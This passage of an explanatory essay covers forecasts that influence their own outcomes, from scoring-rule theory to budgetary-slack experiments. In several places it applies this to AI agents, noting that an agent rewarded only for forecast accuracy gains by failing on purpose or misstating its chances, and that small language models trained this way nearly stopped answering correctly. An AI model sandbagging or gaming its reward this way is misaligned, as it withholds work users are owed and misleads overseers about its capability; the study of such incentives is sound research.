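
If the developer rewards only forecast accuracy, the agent does better with the low forecast, which leads to failure nine times in ten. Both forecasts are honest and would pass a calibration check. If the developer adds a correctness reward L above 0.2, the agent does better with the high forecast.

Under the Brier score, the penalty p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5, so the agent does best at whichever fixed point is further from 0.5. This can be the higher one. If two hours of work gave a 95% chance of success, the high forecast would have a penalty of 0.0475 and would score better than the low one even without a correctness reward. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no event under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest.

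### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

In the example above, small changes to the forecast have no effect unless they cross 0.5. Influence is often more gradual. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of q, the chance of a run is

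f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasting 0.1 or 0.9 gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. But if the AI forecasts a run with certainty, the chance of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate, and it makes a run more likely than any accurate forecast would.

The expected penalty for a forecast that influences the result is

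(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

Close to a fixed point, a small misstatement adds almost nothing to the first term, because the gap is squared, but it changes the second term in direct proportion to its size. A forecaster can therefore gain by moving the forecast slightly towards whichever side makes the result more predictable, unless the fixed point is exactly 0.5 or the forecast has no influence there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth strictly proper scoring rules. If f comes from a broad random family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both best-scoring and a fixed point.

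Chan works this out for a simple model called drift, in which the forecast pulls the chance of success a fraction α of the way from its original value p towards q. Under the Brier score with α below one half, the best forecast is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 and 1. An agent could cause this kind of drift in its own work if, for instance, a low number in its transcript led it to stop searching sooner. The table uses α = 0.25. Its last two columns extend the calculation to a reward that also pays for success.

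| Original chance p | Best forecast, accuracy only | Resulting chance | Best forecast, L = 1 | Resulting chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.163 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.388 | 0.60 | 0.450 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.613 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.838 | 1.00 | 0.850 |

If an agent with a 20% chance of success is rewarded only for accuracy, it scores best by forecasting 5%, which lowers its real chance to about 16%. Adding the correctness reward leads the agent to overstate its chances on every task, because a higher forecast makes success more likely and success is now rewarded. A reward of L = 1 still prevents deliberate failure here, but it doesn't make the agent forecast honestly.

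In Chan's other model, reversion, an extreme forecast pulls the chance back towards 50%. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay at home if an expert calls victory nearly certain. If the chance is 80% before the forecast, the expert does best to state about 68%, which moves the real chance to about 76%. An agent that grew careless after a confident forecast would have the same reason to understate its chance of success.

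### Limits on the error, and remedies

The more strongly a forecast influences the result, the further the best-scoring forecast can be from the real chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound for the Brier score that limits this gap to the steepness of f multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. With a steepness of 0.25, as in the table, the gap is at most 12.5 percentage points. Their bound for the logarithmic score at the same steepness is about 5.6 points. The logarithmic score is therefore safer against this distortion, but on very hard tasks an agent can still score higher under it by failing deliberately, however large the finite reward for correctness.

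They also simulated 948 random problems with five possible outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases.

For events with two outcomes, the developer can make the error as small as they like. Let W(p) again be the best expected reward when the chance of success is p. If the best-scoring forecast lies between 0 and 1, its error equals the steepness of f multiplied by W′/W″. If the developer chooses a rule with W(p) = e^(Kp), that ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large K keeps the error small. This W also rises with p, so the rule never rewards failing.

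Keeping the error within one percentage point at a steepness of 0.25 requires K = 25, and the rule then penalizes a small misstatement near 0.9 almost 500 million times as heavily as the same misstatement near 0.1. A model trained this way would learn almost nothing about forecasting on hard tasks. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a version of this defect.

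With three or more outcomes, even an absurd rule doesn't help, because for any rule the developer designs, some functions f leave an error that shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence. This matters if an agent has to give separate probabilities that its patch will pass all, some or none of the tests. If the developer asks only for the chance that the patch passes them all, there are just two outcomes.

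Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed sum and charging it for failed audits, with an expected charge that grows with the gap between the forecast and p. The forecaster then does best by stating p. Adding the audit to a proper scoring rule reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it. In the first row of the table, an expected charge of ½(q − p)² moves the best forecast from 0.05 to 0.125, and no finite charge moves it to 0.2.

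The auditor has to know p, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a charge on an algorithm. A developer could estimate p by running the agent on the same task many times without asking for a forecast, then subtract the charge from the agent's reward, but this would be expensive. Reversion raises a harder problem, because an expert who truthfully reports an original chance of 0.8 lowers it to 0.69. The audit would then reward a forecast that is wrong by the time anyone uses it.

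Developers can instead train the forecast as though it had no influence. They observe how often the event happens after the current forecast, move the forecast to that frequency, and repeat. If this process converges, it reaches a fixed point. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.476 and eventually to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.718 and eventually to 0.9. The final forecast is honest, but its starting point determines whether the bank probably survives. Ordinary reinforcement learning on whole episodes differs because it also reinforces whatever the agent did to make the forecast come true.

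### Influence through later effort

Some forecasters influence the result only by what they do after forecasting, and the forecast itself has no effect. A proper rule then keeps the forecast accurate, but the forecaster's actions can distort the result. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied such forecasters in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. For example, a company's internal betting market on a product launch could reward employees for sabotaging the launch.

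*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) shows how the size of the reward matters. A worker has to photograph a place tomorrow and forecasts whether she will go in the daytime or at night. Going in the daytime is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain. Going at night is worth 0, 5 and 8 in the same conditions. The chance of sun is 70%, of cloud 20% and of rain 10%.

If the most she can earn for accuracy is 5, she does best to forecast a 90% chance of daytime and go at night only if it rains, which suits her anyway. If the most she can earn is 10, she does best to forecast daytime with certainty and then go out in the rain, giving up 8 to make her forecast come true. She switches when the maximum is about 8.5. Her forecast is accurate in both cases, so the requester would see nothing wrong.

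Software teams can manipulate completion dates in a similar way. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) models a manager who forecasts when a worker will finish a task, and a worker who can slow down or hide that the task is done. If the forecast is six days and the score depends only on the squared error, a worker who could finish in four days has a reason to wait until day six.

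Bacon and colleagues show that the worker's score has to fall as the task takes longer, whatever the forecast was. For tasks of at most ten days, one rule that satisfies this is

−(x − q)² + x² − 20x,

where x is the actual number of days and q the forecast. The last two terms don't involve the forecast, so an honest estimate of the average is still best. With a forecast of six, finishing on day four now earns 16 points more than finishing on day six.

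The same idea closes the partial-credit loophole that the L = 1 Brier reward leaves open. If the result y can be any fraction from 0 to 1, the developer can replace the correctness reward y with y², which gives

y² − (q − y)² = 2qy − q².

The new formula doesn't change the reward for complete successes and failures, because y² = y when y is 0 or 1. For partial results, a better result never earns a lower reward. In the earlier example, spoiling each complete fix raised the agent's average reward from 0.04 to 0.0625. Under the new formula, spoiling lowers the average to about 0.016.

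A forecaster can also influence events through someone else's decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster who gains if the mayor responds to a forecast of rain by moving a ceremony indoors, because a relative owns a banquet hall. The mayor can restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest by adding a payment that offsets this interest, but she has to know how large the interest is.

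### Students who forecast their own wins

Clark and Friesen (2003), in *Rational Expectations of Own Performance*, tested whether people perform worse than they could to protect a forecast. They had 239 students in New Zealand play one-minute rounds of two games. In one, players searched a spreadsheet for the highest value of a hidden function, and in the other they decoded five-letter words. Before each set of ten rounds, players forecast how many they would win. Some sessions set a fixed standard for winning, while in others the best five of twelve players won each round.

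Each win earned 2 points. In 16 of the 20 sessions, a player who forecast P wins and achieved W also earned

5 − (P − W)²/20.

Points raised the player's chance of winning a $30 prize instead of an $8 one. Clark and Friesen chose the point values so that players would never gain by deliberately losing a round, since they would lose 2 points and save at most 0.95. If forecasts and wins are written as fractions of ten, the scheme is equivalent to a Brier reward with L = 4, twice the minimum for results that can be fractions.

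Clark and Friesen found no significant difference in effort between players who earned points for accurate forecasts and players who didn't. For each order of the two games, they compared 48 players who earned the points with 24 who didn't, using measures such as the number of moves and keys pressed. The comparison covered only the sessions with five winners per round. The average win rate couldn't fall in those sessions, so only the effort measures could have revealed rounds lost on purpose, and with so few players they might not have detected an occasional one. The accuracy points also didn't improve the forecasts.

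When the word game with a fixed standard came first, players forecast 3.7 wins on average for the second set and won 4.8. When it came second, they forecast 3.6 and won 5.3. All of these players earned points for accuracy, so someone determined to match their forecast would have stopped winning on reaching it, but on average players went well past it. Nobody was using the forecasts to set a target, and Clark and Friesen suggest that players failed to foresee how much they would improve.

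The article that followed, Clark and Friesen's *Overconfidence in Forecasts of Own Performance* (2009), also reports that underconfidence or no average error was far more common than overconfidence. Underconfidence was greatest among those who put in more or better effort, which is the opposite of what deliberate failure would produce.

### Changing the forecast instead of the result

People with a financial stake in a result may adjust their stated forecast rather than try to change the result. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, used theory and an experiment to study how proper scoring rules bias reports when the payments rise, and when the forecaster has a financial stake in the event or can hedge by taking another action. They found complex distortions in the beliefs people reported, but did not study effort.

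A stake in the outcome can lower a forecast. Suppose a risk-averse woman, who values money by its square root, has a 60% chance of finishing a project. She is paid 1 − (q − y)² for her forecast, where q is the probability she states and y is 1 if she finishes and 0 if she doesn't. With no other money at stake, she does best to state about 0.58. If finishing also brings a bonus of 1, her best forecast drops to about 0.50, because a lower forecast partly insures her against losing the bonus by paying her more if she fails. She still wants to finish, since with that forecast she receives 1.75 if she succeeds and 0.75 if she fails.

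Company managers who publish earnings forecasts have far more at stake than students do, because they may face lawsuits or lose their reputation for accuracy if they miss. In 1999, Kasznik tested the hypothesis that such managers use accounting choices to move reported earnings towards their forecasts, raising earnings that would otherwise fall short and lowering those that would otherwise come in above. Kasznik expected managers to suffer more from forecasting too high than too low, and found that firms in danger of falling short of their forecast adjusted reported earnings upwards.

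Even a downward adjustment of this kind would differ from deliberate failure, because the company has still done the business and the adjustment mostly moves profit from one year to another. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* reports some evidence that firms also change their real operations, as well as their accounts, to meet or beat analysts' annual forecasts. These managers too were trying to raise the result to the forecast.

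Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal found in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, managers relied less on accounting choices that raise earnings and more on earnings guidance, the statements companies use to steer analysts' forecasts. As inflating earnings became riskier, managers put more effort into influencing the forecasts they were trying to beat.

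### How often people fail on purpose

None of these studies documents people doing worse on purpose to make a forecast come true. Students beat their forecasts, and managers raised their results or influenced the forecasts. But these findings are little evidence of what people would do if they gained more by failing than by succeeding, because in these settings they generally didn't.

Paying forecasters for output is the clearest restraint on deliberate underperformance. In Clark and Friesen's games, a player with a 40% chance of winning each round expected 8 points per set from winning. If rounds are independent, that player lost only about 0.12 points on average through bad luck when forecasting honestly. Predicting zero and losing every round would have saved the 0.12 points but given up the 8. The accuracy points would have had to be about 67 times as large for this strategy to break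 even. Managers' pay and reputations also usually depend on both earnings and accurate forecasts.

The small stakes in the students' games may also have kept them from holding back. Clark and Friesen warn that players might hold back if the reward for accuracy were larger relative to the reward for winning. Pride is a plausible third restraint, but nobody can measure its effect when trying also pays best. A better test would pay students for accuracy alone, so that predicting no wins and doing nothing earned a perfect score. If most students still kept decoding words, something other than pay would have to explain it. Small language models trained on a similar reward almost stopped giving correct answers.

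## Budgetary slack: understating a forecast that will be used as a target

The students in Clark and Friesen's games won more rounds than they forecast, but nobody used their forecasts to set their targets, as companies usually do. A sales manager forecasts her region's sales for next year, head office writes the figure into her budget, and her bonus depends on how actual sales compare with it. Budgetary slack is the gap between what she expects to sell and the lower figure she proposes. She can create it most easily if she knows more than head office about what the region can sell.

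The practice is common and not very secret. In a 1973 study by Mohamed Onsi, 80% of middle managers said they bargained for slack, and top managers said they had at least a rough idea of how much there was.

### Beating a forecast and matching it

Whether a worker earns more by understating a forecast depends on how her pay is calculated from it. Suppose she can comfortably make 12 units, and she names a target T before making y units. One employer pays her 1 for every unit above the target. Another pays a fixed salary minus the square of the gap between target and output. The table leaves out the fixed salary.

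| What she does | Pay for beating the target | Pay for matching the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names 12, makes 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Names 6, makes 12 | 6 | −36 |
| Names 0, makes 12 | 12 | −144 |
| Names 6, makes 6 | 0 | 0 |

If a worker is paid 1 for each unit she makes above a target she sets herself, lowering the target by one unit raises her pay by 1. Her best strategy is to set the target at zero and then make as many units as she can. The employer still gets the output but learns nothing from her forecast.

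If a worker is paid for matching her target, she loses money by understating it and then working normally. A low target helps her only if she lowers her output too. Forecasting 6 and making 6 earns her as much as forecasting 12 and making 12, for half the work. Language models rewarded only for accurate forecasts have the same incentive to fail deliberately.

### Lying about budgets and gaming results

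Many company bonuses combine the two problems, because they reward managers for reaching a target and then stop rising soon afterwards. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a typical scheme. The manager earns a fixed salary until performance reaches about 80% of target, when she also receives a lump-sum bonus. The bonus then grows with performance up to a cap, often at 120% of target.

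Jensen argues that such schemes make people lie when they set the budget. At one large drinks company, a regional sales head forecast far too little demand for a quarter so that he could easily beat the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season. Senior managers who expect low forecasts exaggerate what their subordinates can do, so none of the figures in the budget are honest estimates.

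The schemes also lead people to manipulate results once the target is set. A manager just short of the threshold has a reason to bring sales forward. One maker of heavy equipment shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time, then finished assembling them at great expense in a warehouse near the customer.

A manager who has no hope of reaching the threshold has the opposite incentive. Lowering this year's profit doesn't reduce her bonus and can make next year's easier to earn. Jensen watched the top managers of a manufacturing company announce a price rise for 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before the year ended. When it became clear in November that the managers would miss their bonus targets anyway, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Managers close to the cap also gain by postponing profits, since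 further profit this year adds nothing to their bonus.

Most of Jensen's evidence consists of cases like these, which show that the behaviour happens but not how much it reduces output. To estimate that, he relies mainly on the sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded what he and his colleagues produced. Roy estimated in 1952 that output would have risen by 33–150% if the workers had stopped holding back. Jensen suggests that gains of 50–100% are available wherever similar problems exist, but one shop is weak evidence for such a general claim.

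Jensen's remedy is to keep budgets for planning but take them out of the pay formula. If a manager's bonus rises in a straight line with profit, she earns the same bonus whether the target was high or low, so she has no financial reason to lie about the target. Some people may misreport even without a financial reason. Jensen cites an experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues in which people reported their own performance. Among those who had come close to a goal, 48% lied when reaching it earned them money and 34.8% lied when it earned them nothing. Among people in similar circumstances who were told only to do their best, 14.8% lied.

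Straight-line pay also gives nobody a reason to forecast well. The models that Tan and colleagues trained for correctness alone had nothing to gain from a false forecast, but they were still poorly calibrated. Removing the reason to lie may be enough for a manager who already has a good estimate, but an agent that must first learn how often it succeeds needs some reward for learning it.

### A target the enterprise chooses for itself

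Soviet planners needed forecasts because one factory's output was another's raw material. Under the old bonus system, factory managers understated what they could produce to get a lower target. A reform begun in 1971 tried to change this by letting factories choose their own targets and paying them more for choosing higher ones. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyzes the incentives created by the new bonus formula.

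The planners begin by announcing a provisional target T₀ and a provisional bonus B₀. The enterprise then names its own target T, which changes its planned bonus to

B₀ + β(T − T₀).

At the end of the year it has produced y. If y is above T, the enterprise receives an extra α for each unit of surplus. If y is below T, it loses γ for each unit of shortfall. The scheme works only if

0 < α < β < γ.

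An enterprise that knows what it will produce does best to forecast that amount. If its forecast is one unit too low, it earns α for the extra unit instead of the β it would have earned by including that unit in the forecast. If its forecast is one unit too high, it gains β for the higher forecast but loses γ for the shortfall. Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above β.

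Output is usually uncertain, so suppose the enterprise considers raising its target by one small unit. If it goes on to beat the target, it gains β − α from having promised that unit. If it falls short, it loses γ − β. Write P for the chance of reaching the target. Raising the target is worthwhile as long as

P(β − α) > (1 − P)(γ − β),

and the enterprise should stop when the two sides are equal. Solving for P gives Weitzman's result that the enterprise chooses a target it will reach with probability

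P = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

For example, let α = 0.7, β = 1.0 and γ = 1.3, and let the provisional target and bonus both be 10. The enterprise will produce 10, 12 or 14 units, each with probability 1/3. The table shows its bonus.

| Target it names | Produces 10 | Produces 12 | Produces 14 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| 12 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 14 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

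The formula gives P = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the enterprise should name its median output, which is 12. (No target here has exactly an even chance, because output comes in steps of two.)

An enterprise that names 10 and deliberately produces exactly 10 is paid only 10. Its forecast is perfect, but it earns less than the 11.6 it could expect by naming 12 and producing as much as it can. The enterprise earns more for a higher target in itself, and in every row of the table it also earns more for higher output.

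Rearranging the formula shows why. The bonus can also be written as

B₀ + β(y − T₀) − penalty,

where the penalty is β − α for each unit above the target and γ − β for each unit below it. In the example, the enterprise earns 1 for every unit it produces and loses 0.3 for every unit of forecasting error in either direction. This is the same design as a correctness reward combined with a Brier penalty, and here the reward for results is large enough to rule out deliberate failure whenever α is positive.

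Weitzman suggests using the same scheme for government contracts. A company that builds an experimental reactor knows more than the government about its likely cost. If the company bears only part of any overrun and keeps an even smaller part of any saving, it has a reason to misstate its first estimate. If y stands for costs, counted as negative output, the formula would encourage the company to give its best estimate at the start.

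### What the enterprise can still manipulate

The enterprise can still gain by manipulating the provisional target, T₀. If it persuades the planners to lower T₀ from 10 to 8 and leave the provisional bonus at 10, it earns 2 more at every level of output. The formula rewards honesty about T but not about T₀, so the enterprise can still argue for a low target when T₀ is set. Weitzman assumes that planners set T₀ from their own knowledge, and notes that the scheme does not entirely remove the incentive to hold back when good results lead to higher targets later.

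The enterprise may also want to move output from one year to the next, as Jensen's managers did. A unit above this year's target earns 0.7. The same unit earns 1.0 if the enterprise hides it in a warehouse and adds it to next year's target. An enterprise that is one unit short has a reason to rush out a unit early, which saves 1.3 this year and loses 1.0 next year.

Risk aversion can also bring back some slack. In the table, naming 12 earns more on average than naming 10 but pays less if the year goes badly. Suppose the provisional bonus is only 1, which lowers every figure in the table by 9, and the manager values money by its square root. Naming 10 is then worth 1.50 to her on average and naming 12 is worth 1.49, so she names 10. Naming 14 could leave her owing money. Weitzman shows that more risk-averse managers set more cautious targets.

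### Why effort can stop at the target

The calculation so far assumes that output depends only on luck. Suppose the enterprise can also produce extra units by working harder, but will do so only if each one adds more than 1.1 to the bonus. An extra unit adds 1.3 below the target and only 0.7 above it, so the enterprise makes up any shortfall but stops working harder once it reaches the target.

Weitzman shows that the enterprise then chooses its target by the same formula, with the cost of effort in place of γ. In the example, the best target is 14, which is worth 11.8 on average after the cost of effort is subtracted, compared with 11.73 for a target of 12. The enterprise will produce 14 in both good and bad years, which suits a planner who has promised those units to another factory.

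The drawback appears when work goes better than expected. Halfway through the year, the enterprise may discover a way to make more units for an effort of only 0.8 each. If it had known in advance, it would have promised and made them. But because it didn't promise them, they earn only 0.7 each, so it doesn't make them.

Stopping may be the right decision. Weitzman recommends setting β to the value of a unit the planners were told to expect, α to the value of an unexpected unit, and γ to the harm done by an unexpected shortage. If nobody has planned to use a surplus machine part, it may be worth only 0.7, in which case it should not be made at a cost of 0.8.

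The argument applies poorly to work whose value does not depend on advance notice. A fixed software bug, for example, is usually worth as much to a company whether or not anyone predicted the fix. Weitzman's recommendation would then make α equal to β, but the formula would give P = 1, so the best target would be the lowest output the enterprise is certain to reach. To get an informative forecast, the principal has to pay less for unexpected successes than they are worth, so she gets less effort beyond the target.

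### A percentile and not a probability

The scheme gets the enterprise to name one point in its range of possible outputs. With the coefficients above, that point is the median. The planners cannot tell from a target of 12 whether output could vary between 10 and 14 or between 2 and 22.

For a single task that either succeeds or fails, the answer contains even less information. Let y be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and set the provisional target and bonus to zero. An agent that names 1 earns 1.0 if it succeeds and loses 0.3 if it fails. An agent that names 0 earns 0.7 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Naming 1 is better when the chance of success is above 0.5, and naming a number in between is never better than both. An agent with a 51% chance of success and an agent with a 99% chance should both name 1.

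A developer could use the scheme to ask how many of 20 software tickets an agent will fix this week. She would get the agent's median forecast, and the agent would still gain from fixing every additional ticket. To know which tickets to check by hand, she would need a probability for each, which requires a scoring rule such as the Brier score.

The two kinds of rule are closely related. The coefficients set the threshold, so raising γ to 3.7, for instance, makes naming 1 worthwhile only above a 90% chance of success. If the developer keeps γ − α at 1 and averages the forecasting penalty over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, they get half the Brier score. Wu, Liu and colleagues derived the Brier reward similarly, by averaging over users with different confidence targets.

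### Gonik's bonus for salespeople

A sales manager faces the planners' problem on a smaller scale, because the factory has to know what to make before customers order it. In *Tie Salesmen's Bonuses to Their Forecasts* (1978), Jacob Gonik described a bonus that IBM used in Brazil. The company gave each salesperson an objective O. The salesperson replied with a forecast F, and later sold an amount A. The bonus, as a percentage of a standard amount, was

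- 120F/O if sales equalled the forecast
- 60(A + F)/O if sales were higher
- 60(3A − F)/O if sales were lower.

Take a salesperson with an objective of 500 machines.

| Forecast | Sold 250 | Sold 500 | Sold 750 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 500 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 750 | 0 | 90 | 180 |

An accurate forecast pays the most for any given level of sales, and selling more always pays more, whatever the forecast. Someone who forecasts 250 and sells exactly 250 gets 60, a third of what they would get by forecasting and selling 750.

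This is Weitzman's formula again, with α = 60, β = 120 and γ = 180, all divided by the objective. A salesperson who is uncertain about sales and does not mind risk should therefore forecast the median. An unexpected sale earns only half as much as a promised one, so the penalty for error is steeper than the Soviet minimum. That makes the forecast matter more but weakens the reward for selling beyond it. The scheme also shares the Soviet one's weakness, because halving the objective doubles the whole bonus, so salespeople still have good reason to complain that their territory is poor.

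### How much slack people build

Since the 1980s, accounting researchers have tested these incentives by paying students to do simple work and letting them set their own budgets. The pay scheme often made a budget of zero the most profitable choice, so purely self-interested students would all have chosen it. In the early experiments, students set budgets far above zero.

In a 1985 experiment, Mark Young found that people's dislike of risk was an important influence on how much slack they built. Participants who knew that their superior would learn how much they could produce reported more social pressure to be truthful, and those who reported more pressure built less slack.

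*Slack in participative budgeting* (Waller, 1988) compared a scheme that rewards slack with a truth-inducing scheme, under which a person does best by naming an honest target. Under the scheme that rewarded slack, people set their budgets at about 80% of what they expected to produce, although a budget of zero would have paid best. Switching to the truth-inducing scheme significantly reduced slack only among people who were neutral about risk. A possible reason, based on the square-root example above, is that a cautious person has some motive to understate even under Weitzman's formula.

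Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) compared two pay schemes, one of them truth-inducing, and varied whether the superior knew what the subordinate could do. The truth-inducing scheme lowered slack when the subordinate had private information. When the superior already knew, the two schemes produced about the same slack, so a principal who can judge what is achievable gains little from a truth-inducing scheme.

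In *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (2002), Douglas Stevens asked why participants in earlier experiments had understated their forecasts by less than would have maximized their pay. Those experiments had lasted only one to three rounds, so some participants may not have understood their incentives. Participants may also have been honest to avoid embarrassment, because other people had counted or seen what they produced.

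Stevens had 52 accounting students decode numbers into letters on a computer for five three-minute rounds. Each round paid $1.35 plus 5 cents for every unit above the budget the student had set. The instructions said the company would like workers to set budgets at their forecast, but that they could choose any level. One group gave the experimenter, who played the manager, both their budget and their previous output. A second group gave him only the budget. The third group gave him neither, so nobody could know how much slack they had built.

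By the last round, average slack was 41% of expected output. It was 36% when the manager saw both figures, 26% when he saw only the budget, and 60% when he saw neither. Only the difference between 26% and 60% was statistically reliable. Students made about 15 units in that round, so slack of 41% earned them a bonus of about 31 cents, compared with about 75 cents for a budget of zero.

The students kept working while they built slack by lowering their forecasts. Their average output rose slightly over the five rounds, as expected when people are paid for every unit above the budget.

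Slack varied widely within every group, with some people building as much as they could and others as little as possible. Students who agreed afterwards that a very low budget would have been unethical built less slack (a correlation of −0.52), as did those who cared what the manager thought (−0.50). These answers are weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because people who have just claimed a lot of slack may prefer to say that it was acceptable. A sense-of-responsibility score from a questionnaire they had completed the day before correlated much less with slack (−0.18).

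Later experiments came closer to the prediction of pure self-interest. In *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* (2008), Jeffrey Schatzberg and Stevens had 96 business students play at least 40 rounds, alternating between producer and manager. When managers had to accept whatever budget they were given, average slack was 82% of expected output in people's first spell as producer and 91% in their second. Before the second spell, they had also experienced other people's slack as managers, and may have come to see it as normal.

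### Honesty in reports of cost

Another group of experiments leaves out effort. The manager learns what a project will cost and reports a figure to headquarters. Headquarters pays that figure without checking it, and the manager keeps anything above the actual cost. Any padding is a plain misstatement, which makes honesty easier to measure.

John Evans, Lynn Hannan and colleagues used this design in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (2001) and found that people often gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly. They generally did not lie more when lying paid more. They were less honest when the contract gave them a smaller share of the total gains, so their honesty seems to have depended partly on whether they thought the arrangement was fair.

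*The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty* (Bryan Church, Jason Kuang and Sarah Liu, 2019) used a similar contract and found far less honesty. The experimenters told 81 students the cost of a batch of steel, which lay between $1,000 and $1,500, and let them keep 10% of any amount they added to it. On a scale where 1 is an honest report and 0 is the largest possible lie, students paid in cash averaged 0.07 if they reported in dollars and 0.26 if they reported the same quantity in pounds of steel. Students paid in tokens, which they then exchanged for cash, averaged 0.12 for both kinds of report.

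Church and colleagues argue that thinking in dollars makes people concentrate on their own gain, while payment in tokens makes a lie feel less serious. But honesty was low in every group, and even the most honest group claimed about three quarters of the available padding. Headquarters was imaginary in this experiment, so no other participant lost money when a student lied, which may have made lying easier.

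The table puts the main results on one scale. The tasks differ, so it gives only a rough comparison.

| Experiment | Condition | Slack as share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waller | Pay scheme that rewards slack | 20% |
| Stevens | Manager sees the budget only | 26% |
| Stevens | Manager sees the budget and past output | 36% |
| Stevens | Manager sees nothing | 60% |
| Schatzberg and Stevens | First spell as producer | 82% |
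| Schatzberg and Stevens | Second spell as producer | 91% |
| Church and colleagues | Reports in pounds, paid in cash | 74% |
| Church and colleagues | Reports in dollars, paid in cash | 93% |

People build less slack into their forecasts than self-interest predicts, but this restraint is fragile. It was weakest when people had practised for many rounds or when their lies harmed no real person, and privacy seems to have weakened it too. A principal who relies on this restraint instead of a sound pay formula is taking a risk, particularly if her workers repeat the same task hundreds of times.

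The wording of the principal's request also affects how much slack subordinates build in. Frederick Rankin, Steven Schwartz and Richard Young (2008) asked some subordinates to state a project's cost and others to propose how to divide its profit. The two requests had the same financial consequences, but only the first required a factual claim. Subordinates who had to state a cost built in less slack, but only when the superior could not reject the budget. When the superior could reject it, they seemed to treat the exchange as a negotiation.

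Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, found that requiring subordinates to make a factual statement in their proposals still reduced slack when the superior could reject the budget. The effect was strong if subordinates could not see how much the superior earned, and weaker if they could. In a second experiment, the superior also set the subordinate's salary. Higher salaries reduced slack, but by less than they cost, and requiring a factual statement still reduced it.

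Pay schemes can affect what people regard as dishonest. In *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, Hobson, Mellon and Stevens asked participants at the end of a budgeting experiment to judge large amounts of slack. On average, those who had worked under a scheme that rewarded slack, and had built a good deal of it, considered it unethical, while those who had worked under a truth-inducing scheme did not. Perhaps people who are never tempted to set a low target have little reason to think of it as a moral matter.

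### When slack buys effort

Slack does not always hurt the company. Managers sometimes use it as a cushion against bad luck, and Kenneth Merchant's 1989 study of profit centres found that corporations allowed it as a reward for good performance. A manager who can see her subordinates' slack but not their effort may do better to tolerate some slack in the hope of getting more effort.

In an experiment by Schatzberg and Stevens, producers named a budget between 0 and 10 units, which the manager saw, and secretly chose how hard to work. Low effort cost the producer 5 cents and produced 6 units on average. High effort cost 20 cents and produced 8. The producer earned 60 cents plus 5 cents for each unit above the budget, and the manager received 20 cents per unit produced, minus the producer's pay. High effort raised their combined expected earnings from $1.15 to $1.40, but the producer's own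 expected earnings were higher with low effort, whatever the budget.

In half the sessions the manager could reject the budget, and a rejection left the manager and the producer with 50 cents each. Average slack fell to about 40% in these sessions. A purely selfish pair should have settled on a budget of 4 and low effort, or 33% slack, so managers accepted somewhat more slack than they had to. Schatzberg and Stevens report that managers who allowed more slack expected more effort and, on average, received it. The link was stronger when the same two people stayed together and the manager could build a reputation for generosity. The higher effort raised the manager's expected pay without lowering the producer's.

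Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers measured slack, which was the gap between the budget and expected output as a share of expected output. Expected output rises with effort, so the same budget of 4 counts as 33% slack with low effort and 50% with high effort. The correlation of 0.41 between the slack managers accepted and the effort they forecast includes this effect.

Slack can also encourage effort for purely financial reasons. With a budget of 10, working hard costs the producer 15 cents and earns no extra bonus, because output never exceeds 10. With a budget of 4 or less, all the additional output earns a bonus, and the net cost of working hard falls to 5 cents. A producer may therefore work harder under an easier budget without feeling any gratitude. Jensen describes the reverse case, in which a chief executive at one multinational imposed much harder targets and left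 the bonus scheme unchanged. Managers gave up on the targets within months and waited for lower ones the following year.

Producers did not work harder in return for slack they took for themselves. When the manager could not reject their budgets, producers built in more than twice as much slack, and experienced producers chose low effort 67% of the time, compared with 59% when the manager could reject. If slack does increase effort, it seems to do so when the person granting it could have refused.

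## The ratchet effect: holding back to avoid a higher target

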